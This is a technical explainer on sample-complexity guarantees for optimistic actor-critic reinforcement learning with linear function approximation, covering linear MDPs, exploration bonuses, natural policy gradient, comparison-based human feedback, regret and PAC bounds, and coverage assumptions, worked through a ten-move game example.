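# Sample complexity of optimistic actor-critic methods with linear function approximation, with observed rewards and with human feedback

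## What is an optimistic actor-critic method with a linear critic?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. An actor-critic method has two parts. The actor is the agent's current policy, its rule for choosing actions. The critic is an estimate of how much reward each action leads to in the long run. The agent acts for a while, refits the critic to what happened, shifts the actor towards the actions with higher estimates, and repeats.

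An actor-critic method is optimistic if the critic's estimates tend to be too high where data are scarce. An action that the agent has hardly tried then looks attractive, so the actor gradually chooses it more often, and the new data correct the estimate. The critic is linear if its estimate for action a in state s is φ(s,a)·w, a weighted sum of d known features φ(s,a) with learned weights w. Many methods add another term to this sum to make the estimate optimistic.

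Actor-critic methods are common in practice, but proofs that they can explore an unfamiliar environment came late. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization*, presented what they believed to be the first provably efficient policy optimisation algorithm that explores. Proofs in this field typically establish a sample-complexity guarantee, which is a number of samples that suffices, with high probability, to find a policy close to the best one.

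### States, policies and values

At each step, the agent observes a state s and picks an action a from A possible actions. It receives a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The agent knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities in advance. Every episode starts from the same state and lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. The record of one episode is called a trajectory.

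A policy π assigns a probability πₕ(a|s) to each action a in each state s at each step h. Two functions measure how good it is:

Vₕ^π(s) = the expected total reward from step h to step H, starting in s and following π

Qₕ^π(s,a) = the same, except that the first action is a

The Bellman equation ties them together. Taking action a earns its reward now and the value of wherever it leads:

Qₕ^π(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + E[Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)], and Vₕ^π(s) = Σₐ πₕ(a|s) Qₕ^π(s,a)

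Some papers use an infinite horizon instead of a fixed one, with a discount factor γ below 1, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. No value can then exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This bound is called the effective horizon, and it equals 10 when γ = 0.9.

All the numbers that follow are for one example, a game of ten moves (H = 10) with four options at each move (A = 4) and at most one point per move, so values lie between 0 and 10. The game may have billions of positions, but ten features (d = 10) describe each pair of position and move. The goal is a policy whose expected score is within ε = 1 of the best possible.

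### One round of the method

The algorithm in *Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient* (Liu, Weisz and colleagues, 2023) shows the basic structure clearly. It starts from the uniform policy, which in the example gives every move a probability of 1/4. Round k then goes as follows.

First, the agent plays N episodes with its current policy πₖ and stores the trajectories.

Second, it fits the critic by least squares, working backwards from the last step, after which there is nothing left to earn. At step h it looks for the weights that best predict the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

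ŵₕ = the w that minimises Σ [φ(sₕ,aₕ)·w − rₕ − V̄ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁)]² + λ‖w‖²

This is ridge regression over the stored transitions, where the small penalty λ‖w‖² keeps the weights from becoming too large in directions without data. The bar on V̄ marks an estimate that already includes optimism from the later steps.

Third, it adds a bonus bₕ(s,a) and cuts the result off so that it stays between 0 and H:

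Q̄ₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)·ŵₕ + bₕ(s,a), with V̄ₕ(s) = Σₐ πₖ,ₕ(a|s) Q̄ₕ(s,a)

Because the last formula averages over πₖ, the critic evaluates the current policy. A purely value-based method would take the maximum over actions instead and have no separate actor.

The usual bonus is the elliptical one. Let Λ be the sum of φφᵀ over the transitions stored for that step, plus λ times the identity matrix. Then

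b(s,a) = β √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a))

for some constant β. The name comes from the fact that the feature vectors with equal bonus form an ellipsoid. The formula looks forbidding, but in the simplest case it only counts visits. Suppose that every state-action pair has a feature of its own, so that φ(s,a) is a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else ("one-hot" features). Each visit to (s,a) then adds 1 to a single diagonal entry of Λ. After n visits that entry is n + λ, its inverse is 1/(n + λ), and the bonus is β/√(n + λ). With λ = 1 this has exactly the form β/√(n + 1) that Liu and colleagues use when states and actions fit in a table.

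With general features, the same expression reflects how much data the agent has in a direction. Suppose there are two features, β = 10, λ = 1, and the data are 99 visits to pairs with φ = (1, 0). Then Λ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Any pair with φ = (1, 0) gets a bonus of 1, even if the agent has never tried it. A pair with φ = (0, 1) gets the full 10, and one with φ = (½, ½) gets about 5. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, interpret m = 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples along φ, which makes the bonus β/√m. Their proof needs β of order dH, which is 100 in the running example before constants and logarithms, so the bonus falls to 1 only after about 10,000 effective samples.

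Fourth, the actor moves. The standard choice in this literature is the natural policy gradient, or NPG:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) = πₖ(a|s) · exp(η Q̄(s,a)) / Z(s)

Here η is a step size, and Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The method applies this update at every step h, using that step's own policy and critic.

For example, suppose a state has two actions, each with current probability 0.5, with fitted values of 6 and 4 and η = 0.1. Without the bonus, the new weights are 0.5 × e^0.6 ≈ 0.911 and 0.5 × e^0.4 ≈ 0.746, which sum to 1.657, so the new probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. With one-hot features, β = 10 and λ = 1, if the agent has tried the first action 99 times and the second only 3 times, the bonuses are 1 and 5, and the optimistic values are 7 and 9. The same formula then gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. The actor now favours the action with the lower fitted value,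 because that action's value is more uncertain and so its bonus is larger.

The proofs use far smaller steps than this. Liu and colleagues set η on the order of ε/H³, which is 0.001 in the example. Without a bonus, the first update would then move the probabilities only from 0.5 to 0.5005 and 0.4995. After K rounds, their algorithm returns one of the K policies at random, because the guarantee is for the average policy over those rounds.

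NPG has "gradient" in its name, though no gradient appears in the formula, because its original form takes a gradient step on the policy's parameters. The gradient is first rescaled by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, for a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action, the step reduces to this kind of reweighting, which researchers in online learning call multiplicative weights. That paper writes the update with advantages, Q − V, and an extra factor 1/(1−γ), while *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes it with Q, as above. The two forms are equivalent because subtracting the same V(s) from every action's value changes nothing after renormalisation, and η can absorb the factor.

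A third way to write the step explains its caution. In each state the new policy is the distribution p that maximises

Σₐ p(a) Q̄(s,a) − (1/η) KL(p ‖ πₖ)

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far p has moved from the old policy. Cai and colleagues derive their update from a problem of this kind, and point out that the popular algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) solves the same one.

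*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that in the discounted setting, if the actor is given the exact Q-values at each update, NPG with a suitable step size needs at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates to come within ε of the best policy. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 200 updates, regardless of the number of states and actions. The method needs samples because it has to estimate the Q-values.

One practical puzzle is how the agent can update its policy "in every state" when there are billions of them. It doesn't have to. Starting from the uniform policy, the updates multiply up to

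πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ exp(η [Q̄₁(s,a) + … + Q̄ₖ(s,a)])

where the subscripts now number the rounds. The agent can store the past critics and work out the probabilities only for the states it actually reaches. Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, call this an implicit policy, in contrast to one with parameters of its own.

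### The linear MDP

Least squares can only find a good critic if a good linear critic exists. The assumption that secures this is the linear MDP. In the version of Jin and colleagues, both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the known features:

rₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θₕ and Pₕ(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μₕ(s′)

The agent knows φ but does not know the vector θₕ or the d functions of the next state that make up μₕ. The ten-move game, for example, could have ten prototype situations, each with its own average reward and its own distribution over next positions. The features φ(s,a) would then be the proportions of the ten prototypes in the mixture for position s and move a. The tabular case is another special case, with one-hot features and d equal to the number of state-action pairs.

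Every policy's Q is then linear in φ, and the proof takes two lines. Start from the Bellman equation and insert the definitions:

Qₕ^π(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + ∫ Vₕ₊₁^π(s′) Pₕ(ds′|s,a)

= φ(s,a)·[θₕ + ∫ Vₕ₊₁^π(s′) μₕ(ds′)] = φ(s,a)·wₕ^π

The bracket does not depend on s or a, so it is a vector of d weights. The argument does not require V to be linear or to be a true value function, so it also applies to V̄, which appears in the critic's targets and is not linear because it includes square-root bonuses and cut-offs. The expected value of V̄ one step later is therefore linear, and each regression in the backward pass has a correct linear function to estimate.

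The assumption is strong because it restricts how the environment behaves, rather than just what the agent tries. Jin and colleagues also show that it is hard to avoid. If there are finitely many states, each with at least two actions that have different features, the Bellman equation turns every linear Q into another linear Q for every policy only if the transitions are linear in φ. The model is still richer than d = 10 suggests, because each of the ten components of μₕ can be an arbitrary (signed) measure over all the states. No finite sample could therefore determine the transition probabilities, but the critic needs only the expected values of the functions V̄ that arise during learning.

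The original papers use "linear MDP" for two different models. In Cai and colleagues' version, the features also depend on the next state, Pₕ(s′|s,a) = ψ(s,a,s′)·θₕ, and only the d numbers in θₕ are unknown. Liu and colleagues call this version a linear mixture MDP. Neither model contains the other, so a bound for one does not automatically apply to the other.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Methods differ in how the first step of the round handles old trajectories. An on-policy method evaluates each policy only on new data from that policy and discards the rest, whereas an off-policy method keeps all its data. Lin and colleagues compare an on-policy agent that collects N new trajectories in every round with an off-policy agent that adds one trajectory per round to those it has stored.

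With N = 50, the on-policy agent has played 5,000 episodes after 100 rounds but its critic uses only 50 of them, while the off-policy agent has played 100 and its critic uses them all. Reusing old data makes the analysis harder, because the data come from many policies, each of which depended on the data before it, so the usual arguments for independent samples no longer apply directly. Liu and colleagues offer a compromise in which the agent uses one batch for m successive updates before discarding it. Setting m = 1 makes their method purely on-policy.

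### Comparisons instead of rewards

So far the environment has paid out a number at every step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback it doesn't. A person looks at two trajectories, τ and τ′, and says which is better, and each such comparison is one query. The usual way to turn the answers into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring τ is a logistic function of the difference in total reward:

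Pr(τ preferred to τ′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(τ) − R(τ′)]))

If the totals are 6 and 4, the person picks the better trajectory about 88% of the time; if they are 6 and 5.9, this falls to 52.5%. The learner fits the reward function that makes the answers it received most probable. When the reward is linear in the features, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two trajectories' summed features. The learner then improves the policy against the fitted reward. It cannot detect a constant added to every trajectory's total from comparisons, but such a constant doesn't change which policies are best. A more serious problem is that the reward is now an estimate, and a poor one where comparisons are few, so optimism may have to account for uncertainty about the reward as well.

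### The deep-learning algorithm of the same name

A search for "optimistic actor-critic" will probably first turn up a different method, the deep-learning algorithm for continuous control introduced in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019). In continuous control, an action is a vector of real numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The paper addresses a flaw in the leading methods at the time, including Soft Actor-Critic. Those methods train two neural networks as critics and use the lower of the two estimates to guard against overestimation. An actor that greedily follows this low estimate can settle at a false maximum of that estimate and stop trying the actions that would reveal the error.

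Their remedy is to also compute a high estimate, which is the average of the two networks' estimates plus a multiple of half the gap between them. A separate exploration policy, which must stay close to the main one, shifts its actions in the direction that increases the high estimate. The main actor and the critics still train on a low estimate. In the methods with proofs, by contrast, the actor trains on the optimistic critic.

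The algorithm did well on some tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, it finished with an average return of 5,033, against 4,586 for Soft Actor-Critic, when both ran four training steps per iteration. The two performed about equally on the walker task, and the results on HalfCheetah were too noisy to show which was better. Ciosek and colleagues prove a closed formula for the exploration policy but give no bound on the number of samples the method needs. The gap between two networks that learn from the same targets also has no proven relation to the true error, unlike the elliptical bonus in a linear MDP. The 2026 paper by Lin and colleagues has a similar title, but its algorithm belongs with the methods that have proven guarantees.

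## What does a sample-complexity guarantee state, and how low can the count go?

A typical theorem about an optimistic actor-critic method has this form:

With probability at least 1 − δ, after N trajectories, the algorithm returns a policy π̂ such that V₁^π̂(s₁) ≥ V₁^π*(s₁) − ε − bias.

N is a formula in d, H, 1/ε and usually log(1/δ). Researchers call this a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the failure probability δ and "approximately" to the error ε. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the minimum number of samples that secures such a guarantee. A theorem about one algorithm proves only that N samples are enough, so the true minimum may be far lower.

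### The parts of the theorem

The probability is over the randomness in the environment and in the algorithm's choices, not over different environments. The theorem holds for every linear MDP with the given d and H, so N must be large enough for the hardest of them.

The two values measure the policies only from the starting state s₁. This is because, as Liu and colleagues explain, an agent without a simulator may be unable to reach some states and so cannot learn to act well there. In the ten-move game, a policy that meets the guarantee may still play very badly in positions it rarely reaches.

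The comparator policy π* is usually the optimal policy. The bias is error that more data cannot remove, and it is zero if the environment is exactly a linear MDP.

Papers usually report N in a form such as Õ(d³H⁴/ε²). The O omits constant factors and the tilde omits logarithmic factors, which can be large. For example, Jin and colleagues' theorem for their algorithm LSVI-UCB bounds its regret, which is the total shortfall in return against the best policy over all K episodes. The bound is a constant times ι√(d³H⁴K), where ι = log(2dHK/p) and p is the probability that the bound fails. If ι and the constant were both 1, the average regret in the running example would fall to 1 after 10⁷ episodes. But with p = 0.1, ι is about 31, and the number of episodes grows with ι², so it rises to about 9 × 10⁹ even with the constant still set to 1. These formulas show how the requirement grows with d,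 H and 1/ε, but they are poor forecasts for a particular problem.

Algorithms often return a policy picked at random from all the rounds. Liu and colleagues' algorithm does this, and its main theorem guarantees success with probability 1/2 rather than 1 − δ. The proof bounds only the sum of the shortfalls over all rounds, and a small sum means that the policies are good on average but doesn't identify a good one. The last policy may be poor, because an optimistic agent sometimes tries actions whose value is uncertain to learn about them, and it may do so in the last round.

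Some papers treat the whole mixture as the returned policy. The agent then draws one of the policies before each episode and follows it to the end. Averaging the action probabilities in each state would give a different policy. Suppose a two-move game gives a reward of 1 for playing left twice or right twice, and the mixture is equally likely to draw "always left" or "always right". The mixture always gets the reward, whereas the averaged policy chooses each move by a coin toss and gets it half the time.

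### From regret to one good policy

Let Δₖ be the shortfall of the policy played in episode k, so that the regret is Δ₁ + … + Δ_K. If a theorem bounds the regret by C√K, a policy drawn uniformly from the K policies has an expected shortfall of

(Δ₁ + … + Δ_K)/K ≤ C√K/K = C/√K

The average regret, C/√K, is at most ε once K ≥ C²/ε². If the regret bound is C·K^(3/4), the average is C/K^(1/4), and the agent needs C⁴/ε⁴ episodes. With C = 100 and ε = 1, the counts are 10,000 and 100 million. Halving ε multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general rule, in which a regret of f·K^(1−α) becomes (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes. This conversion requires the starting state, or at least its distribution, to be fixed across episodes. Jin and colleagues' regret theorem lets an adversary choose each episode's starting state,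 but they fix it for the conversion.

An expected shortfall of ε is still a weaker guarantee than a shortfall of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Because the shortfall is never negative, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds ε by its mean divided by ε, so reducing the mean to εδ gives the stronger guarantee. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this conversion as common practice. With a regret bound of C√K, it requires C²/(ε²δ²) episodes, which for δ = 0.1 is 100 times the C²/ε² needed for an expected shortfall of ε.

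Repeating the run takes fewer episodes. If one run succeeds with probability 1/2, four independent runs all fail with probability 1/16. Testing each of the four resulting policies for about 1,100 episodes then estimates all four returns to within half a point, with a 0.03 probability of error. If the estimates are that accurate, the policy with the best test score is at most one point worse than the best of the four. The probability that all four runs fail or an estimate is off by more than half a point is below 0.1.

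The factor 1/δ² also disappears if the whole mixture counts as the returned policy. The mixture's shortfall is the average of the Δₖ, so a regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, divided by the number of rounds, bounds the shortfall with the same probability. A similar conversion works for human comparisons, where each round involves two policies. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) applies a concentration inequality to each sequence of policies separately, then adds the failure probabilities.

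All of this assumes that the agent knows when to stop. It can compute K in advance when the bound depends only on d, H and ε. But some regret bounds depend on unknown properties of the environment, such as the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. The agent then needs a stopping rule based on its data, and *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* shows that the agent cannot always achieve the count that the conversion suggests.

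Converting a PAC guarantee into a regret bound loses much more than the reverse. A PAC guarantee does not limit how badly the agent performs while it learns, and it does not require any improvement beyond ε. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives the extreme case of an algorithm that falls short of optimal by ε/2 in every episode. This algorithm satisfies the guarantee, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

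The natural way to get a regret bound is to learn for M/ε² episodes, at a cost of up to H each, and then to play the resulting policy for the rest, at a cost of up to ε each:

regret ≤ HM/ε² + εK

The best choice of ε is about (HM/K)^(1/3), which makes the regret of order (HM)^(1/3)·K^(2/3). *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (2020) does the same calculation for discounted problems and also gets an exponent of 2/3. For example, when M = 10⁵ and K = 10⁹, a regret bound of √(MK) equals 10⁷. Converting this bound into a sample complexity of M/ε² and back gives 2 × 10⁸, which is 20 times as large.

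*Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) proposes a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, that avoids this loss. It bounds the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε, for every ε at once, and implies both a PAC guarantee and a regret bound. Papers use "PAC" both for a bound on the number of bad episodes in an endless run, as here, and for a bound on the number of episodes before the algorithm returns a policy, as in the theorem at the start of this section.

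### Why two bounds may not be comparable

Papers can report different exponents for the same result, and the simplest reason is that they count in different units. One trajectory contains H transitions, so 10⁵ trajectories are 10⁶ samples in the example. Jin and colleagues make an error when converting between these units. They state their regret as √(d³H³T), where T = KH is the number of transitions in K episodes. This equals √(d³H⁴K), which converts to d³H⁴/ε² episodes. The remark after their theorem instead gives d³H³/ε² episodes and d³H⁴/ε² samples, both too low by a factor of H.

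The sample count also depends on how rewards are scaled. Some papers assume that the reward at each step is at most 1, so returns can reach H, while others assume that the total reward over a trajectory is at most 1. An error of ε on the first scale is ε′ = ε/H on the second, so d²H³/ε² and d²H/ε′² are equal. Both are 10⁵ in the example, although the second formula seems to depend far less on the horizon.

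Replacing H with 1/(1−γ) also does not make episodic and discounted bounds comparable. Episodic papers often let the transition probabilities differ from step to step, so there are H separate sets of probabilities to learn, while a discounted MDP has the same transitions throughout. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, point out that letting transitions vary by step adds a factor of √H to the regret of earlier algorithms, and hence a factor of H to the sample count. Discounted regret also adds a shortfall at every transition, while episodic regret adds one per episode. For linear mixture MDPs, Zhou et al. prove that the best possible regret over T transitions is of order dH√T in the episodic setting and d√T/(1−γ)^1.5 in the discounted one. With H = 1/(1−γ) = 10, the discounted formula is about 3 times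 larger, though neither algorithm is worse than the other.

Õ notation drops logarithmic factors, which can hide a dependence on the number of actions, A. In Liu and colleagues' theorem, the number of policy updates is of order H⁴ log A/ε², or about 14,000 in the example, and the Õ in the final count omits the log A. This matters little for four actions, since log 4 is about 1.4. But if there is one action for every pattern of d − 1 plus and minus signs, then A = 2^(d−1) and log A is roughly proportional to d, so the Õ hides a factor of d. Their table comparing algorithms also omits all powers of H, and their text does the same when it gives the count for LSVI-UCB as d³/ε², which leaves out a factor of H⁴, or 10,000 in the example.

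### The benchmark from value-based methods

Value-based methods are the benchmark for actor-critic methods, whose early bounds were much worse. Before each episode, the value-based method LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds) runs the backward regression with the elliptical bonus on all past transitions. It has no separate actor, so each regression target uses the highest estimated value in the next state, and the agent always plays the action with the highest estimate.

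Its regret of √(d³H⁴K) gives d³H⁴/ε² episodes, or 10⁷ in the example. That is a lot for a ten-move game, but a method that stores a separate value for each position and move needs far more. The best rate that Jin and colleagues cite for such tables gives about SAH³/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, or 4 × 10¹² with a billion positions.

Jin and colleagues could not say whether d³ was necessary. The standard hard examples for one-step problems do not have the structure of a linear MDP, so their lower bounds did not apply. Zhou and colleagues built a hard example that does have this structure, a chain of H states with a goal state to the side. The goal gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, so it is best to get there early. At each step of the chain, an action is a list of d − 1 signs. Its probability of leading to the goal is 1/H, plus a tiny amount for each sign that matches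 that step's own hidden list and minus the same amount for each that does not. For K = 10⁵ in the running example, an action that matches every sign succeeds with probability 0.1016 and a random one with 0.1 on average, so the agent needs many episodes to tell them apart.

Any algorithm provably has an expected regret of at least order d√(H³K) on some linear MDP, provided that K is at least about d²H/2. Converting a regret bound that holds for all linear MDPs into an episode count therefore cannot give fewer than about d²H³/ε² episodes, which is 10⁵ in the example.

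This lower bound is on regret, and the reverse conversion is so lossy that the bound does not by itself rule out a method that plays badly while learning but finds one good policy sooner. However, Liu and colleagues list d²/ε² as the optimal sample complexity, omitting H. The hard example also has 2^(d−1) actions, or 512 for d = 10, while the game has four. Tabular MDPs are a special case of linear MDPs, so Jin and colleagues obtain a weaker bound from tabular problems, which corresponds to dH³/ε², or 10⁴ episodes. The two bounds leave open whether having only four actions allows a count between 10⁴ and 10⁵.

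He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, gave an efficient algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, whose regret bound matches the lower bound for large K. "Minimax optimal" means that no algorithm has a better worst case. The regret bound is d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸, up to logarithmic factors, and its leading term is smaller than LSVI-UCB's by a factor of √(dH).

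The √H comes from weighting the regression so that transitions with less predictable outcomes count for less. The variance of the next state's value can be as large as H² at a single step, but over a whole episode the variances add up to only about H², rather than H³. The √d comes from splitting the estimated value function into the true optimal one, V*, and an error. The estimate depends on the same data as the regression, so LSVI-UCB needs a bonus large enough for every value function the algorithm might produce. A smaller bonus is enough for V* because it doesn't depend on the data. The error must still be bounded for every possible estimate, but it shrinks as the agent learns. The algorithm never lets its optimistic estimates rise, which stops the error from growing again, and it updates them only about dH log K times.

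The second term of the bound, d⁷H⁸, does not grow with K, and theorists call it a burn-in cost. It is 10¹⁵ in the example, so the bound guarantees an average regret of 1 only after 10¹⁵ episodes. The optimal first term exceeds it only after 10²⁵ episodes. In November 2026, *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* introduced VA-LSVI-UCB++, which reduces the burn-in to d⁵H⁴, or 10⁹ in the example. Its first term also shrinks when the environment is less random and vanishes in a deterministic one, where the count grows only as 1/ε. The paper's comparison includes ELEANOR, an older algorithm that has no burn-in term but is not computationally efficient.

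| Algorithm | Episodes for error ε | Example, ε = 1 | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | d³H⁴/ε² | 10⁷ | yes |
| ELEANOR | d²H⁴/ε² | 10⁶ | no |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d²H³/ε² + d⁷H⁸/ε | 10¹⁵ | yes |
| VA-LSVI-UCB++ | d²H³/ε² + d⁵H⁴/ε | 10⁹ | yes |
| Limit from the regret lower bound | d²H³/ε² | 10⁵ | – |

If we ignore constants and logarithms, the oldest of the three efficient algorithms has the best guarantee at ε = 1. VA-LSVI-UCB++ improves on that guarantee when ε is below 0.01, a thousandth of the full range of scores, and LSVI-UCB++ improves on it only when ε is below 10⁻⁸.

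## What do coverage assumptions buy, and why do methods without exploration need them?

Every algorithm in the table above is optimistic, but many actor-critic methods add no bonus and learn from whatever their current policy encounters. Theorems about such methods have to assume coverage, which means that the data already include the states that matter.

### A chain that defeats the uniform policy

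Suppose that the only way to score in the ten-move game is to complete one particular sequence of ten moves, which earns one point. In each position along the sequence, one of the four moves continues it and the other three lead to a dead end. The best score is then 1, and every policy is within ε = 1 of it, so this example uses a target error of ε = ½.

The uniform policy completes the sequence with probability 4⁻¹⁰, so the first reward takes an average of 4¹⁰ episodes, about a million. Until then every regression target is 0, so least squares returns weights of 0, and the NPG update leaves the policy uniform because it multiplies all four probabilities by the same factor. With twenty moves, the average wait would be about 10¹² episodes.

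Computing the gradient exactly, without sampling, barely helps. The policy's return is the product of ten probabilities, and for a softmax policy the full gradient has length 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The return is almost zero, even though a gradient this small usually means that a policy is near an optimum. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a general version for a discounted chain with four actions. If the right action has a probability below ¼ in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), although the policy falls short of the best by about H/8 or more. Many higher derivatives are equally small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions do not help either. The proof's conditions are loose, and the proof covers the gradient only for chains of about 560 states or more.

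The chain is easy for an agent that explores, because the chain has only 76 combinations of step, position and move, including those in the dead end. If the agent knows that the chain is deterministic and assumes that every untried move gives the maximum reward, it tries at least one new combination per episode until it finds the best sequence. It therefore needs at most 76 episodes.

NPG would also solve the chain quickly if it had exact Q-values. The plain gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. NPG's rescaling cancels this weight, so the policy changes in all states at once. In the tenth position the right move is worth 1 and the others 0, so NPG soon prefers it. That raises the value of the right move in the ninth position, and so on back to the start. A critic trained on samples cannot learn these values, because it has no data from the tenth position.

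Plain policy gradient can converge slowly even with good coverage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that softmax gradient ascent eventually converges if training episodes can start in every state, but gives no rate and conjectures that convergence can be exponentially slow. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) confirms this with an example in which the number of updates is S raised to a power that is exponential in 1/(1−γ), even with exact gradients and a starting distribution with good coverage.

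### Four measures of coverage

Let dₕ^π(s,a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let μₕ(s,a) be the corresponding probability in the data. The strongest standard condition bounds the concentrability coefficient:

C_conc(μ) = the maximum of dₕ^π(s,a)/μₕ(s,a) over all policies, steps, states and actions

If it equals 100, no policy visits any state-action pair more than 100 times as often as the data do. The mismatch ratio D makes this comparison only for the states that the comparator policy visits:

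D = the maximum of d^π*(s)/μ(s) over all states

A language model has this kind of coverage if it already gives the best responses with reasonable probability.

With a linear critic it is enough to cover directions in feature space. Let Σ_μ be the average of φφᵀ over the data, and Σ* its average over the comparator's states with uniformly random actions. The relative condition number is

κ = the maximum of (wᵀΣ*w)/(wᵀΣ_μw) over all weight vectors w

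Since wᵀΣw is the average of (φ·w)², κ is the largest factor by which a linear function's mean square can increase from the data to the comparator's states. If the actions in the data are uniformly random, κ ≤ D ≤ C_conc, so bounding κ is the weakest of the three assumptions.

D can be much larger than κ. Suppose there are a million positions with two moves each, and that left always has φ = (1, 0) and right always has φ = (0, 1). The data contain all positions equally often, with left chosen 90% of the time. The comparator spends all its time in one position and chooses each move half the time. Then D = 1/10⁻⁶, or a million. Σ_μ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and Σ* has 0.5 and 0.5, so κ is the larger of 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1, which is 5. κ is small because data from other positions are just as informative about the two weights, and it is as high as 5 only because the right move is somewhat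 rare in the data. If the data never included the right move, κ would be infinite.

A small κ is also easier to arrange in advance. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that some distribution over at most d² state-action pairs achieves κ ≤ d for every comparator. Finding this distribution requires only the features, whereas making D small generally requires knowing which states the optimal policy visits. However, training episodes must be able to start at those pairs, which is possible in a simulator but not for an agent that always starts in s₁.

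The fourth measure, coverability (C_cov), describes the environment rather than the data. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. They prove that it equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy can reach each pair, taken at the step where this sum is largest. In the version of the ten-move game with ten prototype situations, the probability of any next position is at most the sum of its probabilities under the ten prototypes. Each prototype's probabilities sum to 1, so the total over all positions is at most 10. With four moves available in each position, coverability is at most 40, even with billions of positions.

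For the chain, with data from the uniform policy and one-hot features, the four measures are:

| Measure | What it compares | Value in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrability | data with every policy | 4¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000 |
| Mismatch ratio | data with the comparator's states | 4⁹ ≈ 260,000 |
| Relative condition number | data with the comparator's features | 4⁹ ≈ 260,000 |
| Coverability | best possible data with every policy | 8 |

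An optimistic agent can benefit from the 8 without being given the good distribution. Xie and colleagues prove this for GOLF, a value-based algorithm that keeps every value function consistent with its data and follows the most optimistic one. If the total reward per episode is at most 1 and the finite set F of candidate value functions is closed under the Bellman operator, GOLF's regret over K episodes is of order H√(C_cov·K·log|F|), up to logarithmic factors.

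The proof treats a state-action pair as new until the total probability of visiting it under past policies reaches a threshold proportional to its probability under the ideal distribution. At each step, the probabilities of visiting new pairs sum to at most 2C_cov over all episodes, which is 16 in the chain. Once a pair is no longer new, the past data are good enough to limit the error. However, GOLF has to search over the value functions for all steps at once, which can be computationally intractable.

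### The NPG guarantee, term by term

The main guarantee for NPG without a bonus is in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. The algorithm makes K updates. For each one it plays N episodes that start at state-action pairs drawn from a distribution ν, and fits a linear critic to the returns by stochastic gradient descent. The expected shortfall of the best of the K policies is at most

(BW/(1−γ)) √(2 log A / K) + √(4Aκ ε_stat/(1−γ)³) + √(4A ε_bias)/(1−γ)

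where B bounds the length of the feature vectors, W bounds the length of the critic's weight vector, and κ compares ν with the comparator. The comparator need not be optimal.

The term with K is the optimisation error, which remains even if the critic is the best linear fit at every update. In the running example, with B = 1 and W = 32, which allows ten weights of up to 10 each, reducing this term to ½ takes about 1.1 million updates.

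ε_stat is the estimation error. It measures how much larger the critic's mean squared error is than that of the best linear fit, on the distribution that generates the critic's data. Coverage enters here, through κ. To see why, start with an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

V^π* − V^π = (1/(1−γ)) · the average of Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) over the comparator's visits

The shortfall depends on action values at the states the comparator visits, but the critic learns from data collected by the current policy. Let u be the difference between the fitted weights and the best ones. The average of (φ·u)² over the data distribution is at most ε_stat. Starting pairs make up at least a fraction 1−γ of that distribution, so the average over ν is at most ε_stat/(1−γ). The definition of κ then bounds the average at the comparator's states by κε_stat/(1−γ). Taking the square root and multiplying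 by the lemma's 1/(1−γ) gives the middle term of the bound, apart from the 4A, which accounts for policies that don't choose actions uniformly.

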